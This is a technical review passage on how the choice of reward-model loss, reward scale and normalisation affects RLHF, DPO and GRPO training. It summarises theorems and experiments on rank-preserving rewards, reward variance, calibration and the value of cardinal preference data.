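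Nishimori and colleagues argue that policy optimisation doesn't need the exact reward. Their Theorem 1 states that if the learned reward is rank-preserving, the policy that maximises it minus the penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference model. The theorem assumes finitely many answers, at least two of them with different true rewards, and a reference model that gives every answer some probability.

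A short proof uses the ratio w(a) = pi(a)/pi_ref(a), which shows how much training multiplies the probability of answer a. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so the gain in average true reward equals the covariance of the true reward and w under the reference model. This covariance is half the average of

(r_true(a) - r_true(b)) (w(a) - w(b))

over two independent draws a and b from the reference model. By the formula for pi*, w(a) rises with the learned reward. If a has a higher true reward than b, it therefore has a higher w too, and the product is positive. If the true rewards are equal, the product is zero. At least one pair has different true rewards, so the average is positive.

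(Nishimori and colleagues use the covariance argument for DPO, and prove the theorem for RLHF by grouping answers with equal true rewards. One step of that proof says that of two answers with different rewards, the better one gains probability and the worse one loses it. In the running example both B and C lose probability. The covariance argument doesn't need this step, so the theorem still holds.)

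The theorem does not establish how large the gain is. Learned rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 have the right order, but at a beta of 1 they raise the average true reward only from 1.33 to 1.34.

The guarantee also leaves out the penalty, which the full objective subtracts from the average true reward. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so judges are almost evenly divided on every pair. The reference model scores 0.133 on the full objective, and the best policy scores 0.141. Ramp rewards of 2, 1 and 0 raise the average true reward to 0.224, consistent with the theorem, but the penalty of 0.266 brings the total down to -0.04. With ramp rewards of 101, 1 and 0, the total is -0.80. Both totals are below the reference model's score, so by the developer's own objective, not training would be better.

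Finally, the theorem applies only when every pair is in the right order, which real reward models don't achieve. When some pairs are in the wrong order, the scale of the rewards can determine whether training helps. Suppose the learned rewards for the original three answers are 2, 2.1 and 0, so that A and B are the wrong way round. Training with a beta of 1 still raises the average true reward from 1.33 to 1.83. If the learned rewards are multiplied by 50, training instead gives B almost all the probability and lowers the average from 1.33 to 1.01.

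### DPO with a symmetric loss

In DPO and its relatives, the implicit reward is defined by the policy itself, as beta log(pi(a)/pi_ref(a)). Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss also maximises the penalised reward, for a reward function that minimises the same loss. The choice of loss therefore determines the policy directly, and a developer cannot rescale the reward in a later step.

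Suppose 52.5% of judges prefer one answer to another, which is a reward gap of 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry model. At a beta of 0.1, the logistic loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the better answer by e, about 2.7. The ramp loss is lowest only when the implicit gap is at least 1, which multiplies the odds by at least 22,000. The sigmoid loss has no minimum, so training keeps raising the odds. Nishimori and colleagues remark that a policy whose implicit reward preserves the ranking still improves on the reference model, and the covariance argument confirms this. But with a symmetric loss, beta no longer balances reward against distance from the reference model, so early stopping has to do it.

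DPO's logistic loss has a similar problem with pairs judged only once, which may be why the sigmoid loss did not visibly hurt results in Nishimori and colleagues' language-model experiments. Those experiments also used win rates, which don't measure how much better one answer is than another.

### Does normalisation remove the scale?

Many developers rescale rewards during reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to divide them all by one constant, such as their overall standard deviation. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, this changes the best policy in the same way as multiplying beta by that constant. If the developer also divides the penalty by the constant, the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change. In both cases, prompts with large reward gaps still have more influence.

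Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, normalises each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. For a group that contains A, B and C once each, the advantages are:

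| Learned rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or exponential loss | 1.34 | -0.27 | -1.07 |
| Squared loss | 1.33 | -0.24 | -1.09 |
| Ramp loss: 2, 1, 0 | 1.22 | 0.00 | -1.22 |
| Ramp loss: 101, 100, 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 | -1.41 |

GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group of responses, which removes their scale but keeps their relative spacing. If the true rewards are 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for one prompt and 3, 1 and 0 for another, both groups get the same advantages. Even with a perfectly recovered reward, GRPO therefore can't account for which prompt matters more.

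In GRPO, the group size determines how much the spacing between rewards affects training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one -1. GRPO then uses only the order, so any two rewards that rank the answers the same way train the same policy. In very large groups, the advantage approaches the centred reward divided by its standard deviation under the current policy. If a prompt has only two possible answers with fixed rewards, the size of the gap between those rewards cancels out at every group size.

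Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's usual penalty leads to a different final policy from the one given by the exponential formula above. To get the RLHF solution, a developer has to replace the penalty with the direct Kullback-Leibler divergence and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of a right answer. In large groups, this function is an arcsine curve, which is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a success rate from 90% to 100% counts about three times as much as raising one from 50% to 60%, although the average reward rises by the same amount. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the arcsine curve to explain why developers shouldn't subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising.

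Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can measurably change the trained policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards with a bonus for diversity, under which training settles on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, the predicted share of one answer is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. These rewards depend on the other answers in the group, unlike those of an ordinary reward model, so the size of the shift may be different with an ordinary reward model.

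Developers accept such distortions because normalisation can make training more efficient. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) explains normalising within each prompt as a way to adapt the step size to that prompt. This method beat both no normalisation and normalisation across all prompts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

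### What happens when rewards are added?

Many systems combine several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety, and the scale of each reward then affects even the order of the answers. Suppose A is 2 more helpful than B, but B is 1 safer, with both gaps measured in the same unit. With exact rewards, A is ahead by 1. If the helpfulness model used the exponential loss and nobody doubled its rewards, A and B would tie. With the squared loss, B would be ahead by 0.35. With the ramp loss, A's lead could be anything from 0 upwards. The choice of loss would therefore matter for best-of-n sampling too.

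*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a medical system that adds checklist scores of 0 or 1 to a reward model's continuous scores. Its developers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, before training, and use these values to put all rewards on a common scale. They don't update the values because the distribution of rewards shifts quickly early in training.

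Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives all the rewards the same spread, but not necessarily the right importance. If nearly all answers are equally safe, for example, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in safety. The division also doesn't correct distorted spacing within a single reward.

GRPO can also hide the size of a win when it sums the rewards before normalising. In a group of two, an answer that beats the other on both of two criteria gets the same advantage as one that beats it on one criterion and ties on the other. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group first, then adding the results. The paper tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With GRPO, average accuracy was 30.2% and 76.3% of answers were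 correctly formatted, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with the new method.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave an accuracy of 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but none of the answers had the right format. Dropping normalisation to preserve the scale of the rewards may therefore leave one reward with no effect.

### Reward variance and training speed

The formula for pi* describes the end of training, but most developers stop long before that. Razin and colleagues find that how quickly a policy improves depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over answers that the current policy is likely to give. If the reward model gives all likely answers nearly the same reward, the gradient is small and training is slow, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

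They prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of -1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound by a factor of 10. Multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes the variance, so in their experiments they first put all reward models on the same scale. The differences they measured therefore come from the relative spacing of the rewards, which rescaling doesn't change.

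The experiments used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. The team trained five reward models on its judgements with the logistic loss and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with each of the six and with the true reward.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
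|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 58.7% to 66.0% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), one of the learned models worked better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, including one designed to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

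The learned models lost their advantage with longer training. Their gains in true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, because the policy exploited their errors. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the reference model. A reward that preserves the ranking but has poor spacing can therefore add a lot of training time, but a large spread doesn't make up for an incorrect ranking.

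The best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. Among four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

### Do reward gaps match observed preferences?

A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two answers' rewards predicts how often judges choose each answer. For example, judges should pick the higher-reward answer in 88% of the pairs where the gap is 2. With finite data, even the logistic loss doesn't guarantee calibration.

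*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares the predictions of public reward models with the recorded choices in four preference datasets. Because the models may be overconfident, it corrects their predictions with histogram binning, which sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the share of pairs in its bin where judges chose the first answer. This can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't provide a corrected reward for each answer, because the corrected log odds of A over B and B over C needn't sum to those of A over C.

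The form of the labels also affects the size of the gaps. Fang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on labels that recorded how annotators' votes split and another on labels that recorded only the winner. The model trained on vote splits produced smaller gaps, as it should when annotators disagree. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice discards the split before any loss function can use it. Fang and colleagues' own method, which adds coarse quality labels for single answers, improved accuracy and calibration on two public benchmarks.

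Reward models are also less reliable where annotators disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the rank correlation between rewards and human ratings on 500 cases. For one large reward model, the correlation was 0.25 on all cases and 0.11 on the 325 where annotators disagreed most. Some of this drop is expected, because average ratings lie closer together when annotators disagree, which makes their order harder to predict.

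Errors in the reward can also depend on which language model wrote the answer. *CHARM* (2025) found that a widely used reward model overvalued the answers of certain language models compared with people's votes in Chatbot Arena. It used Arena scores to adjust the rewards, which also improved agreement with people on models that weren't used to make the adjustment. Such overvaluation changes the gap between two answers' rewards for reasons unrelated to their quality, and switching from one proper loss to another wouldn't remove it.

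*InfAlign* (2024) also calls reward models miscalibrated, but in a different sense. It scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and found that for most prompts the scores weren't proportional to the answers' ranks. Exact Bradley-Terry rewards would usually fail this test too, because answers needn't be evenly spaced in quality. The test is therefore irrelevant to a developer who wants to recover reward gaps, though it is relevant to one who cares about average win rates.

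### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that recovering the ranking is enough. They say that a reward model's purpose is to identify good answers when a language model is in use, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward does this equally well. They propose order consistency as the goal of reward modelling, and show that both ordinary classifiers and the Bradley-Terry model can meet it. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Their argument is sound for best-of-n sampling with a single reward, but it doesn't extend to maximising a reward with a penalty, where an increasing transformation can change the best policy.

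Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the size of the reward does matter. In their example, a developer must choose between two language models. One corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100, and the other improves the style of two other answers, by 0.2 each. The second model gives the better answer to two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every prompt and still disagree about which model is better, because they weight the prompts differently. Their comparison data would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only this data could always choose the right model for both.

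They also prove which changes to the reward are harmless when the goal is the highest average reward over all prompts. A developer can multiply all rewards by one positive number and add a separate constant for each prompt. Any other change, including multiplying by a different factor for each prompt, can make a worse model look better. The order of the rewards is therefore enough to choose among answers to one prompt, but not to judge a network that improves on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum observed such trade-offs in a DPO run, where the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples during training.

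The impossibility proof assumes that judges never err, so it doesn't cover Bradley-Terry judges, whose choice frequencies reveal the size of reward gaps. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is the wrong measure of how much better one answer is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. These preferences are equally common, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same reward gap. The objection applies even when the reward is recovered exactly, because the logistic loss measures gaps in units of the judges' noise, which may have little to do with how much an improvement matters.

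Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and annotators reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A variant of DPO then fits the implicit reward gaps to these amounts with a squared loss. The squared loss doesn't distort the gaps here because its target is the gap itself, and true gaps add up across pairs.

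In the paper's most direct test, annotators judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training with the amounts chose a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which uses only the order. The two methods made the same choice in all but 48 of these small problems.

A larger experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using a reward model as the true reward. Training on exact reward gaps led to a 50% higher average reward than DPO. But the labels used for DPO always marked the answer with the higher reward as the better one, so they contained no information about the size of the gaps. The experiment therefore shows the value of that information, but it doesn't measure how much of it the logistic loss could have recovered from noisy judgements.

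With real annotators, the benefit was smaller. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by what annotators would pay raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Training on amounts therefore hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it made the model more likely to be right on the pairs that annotators cared about most.
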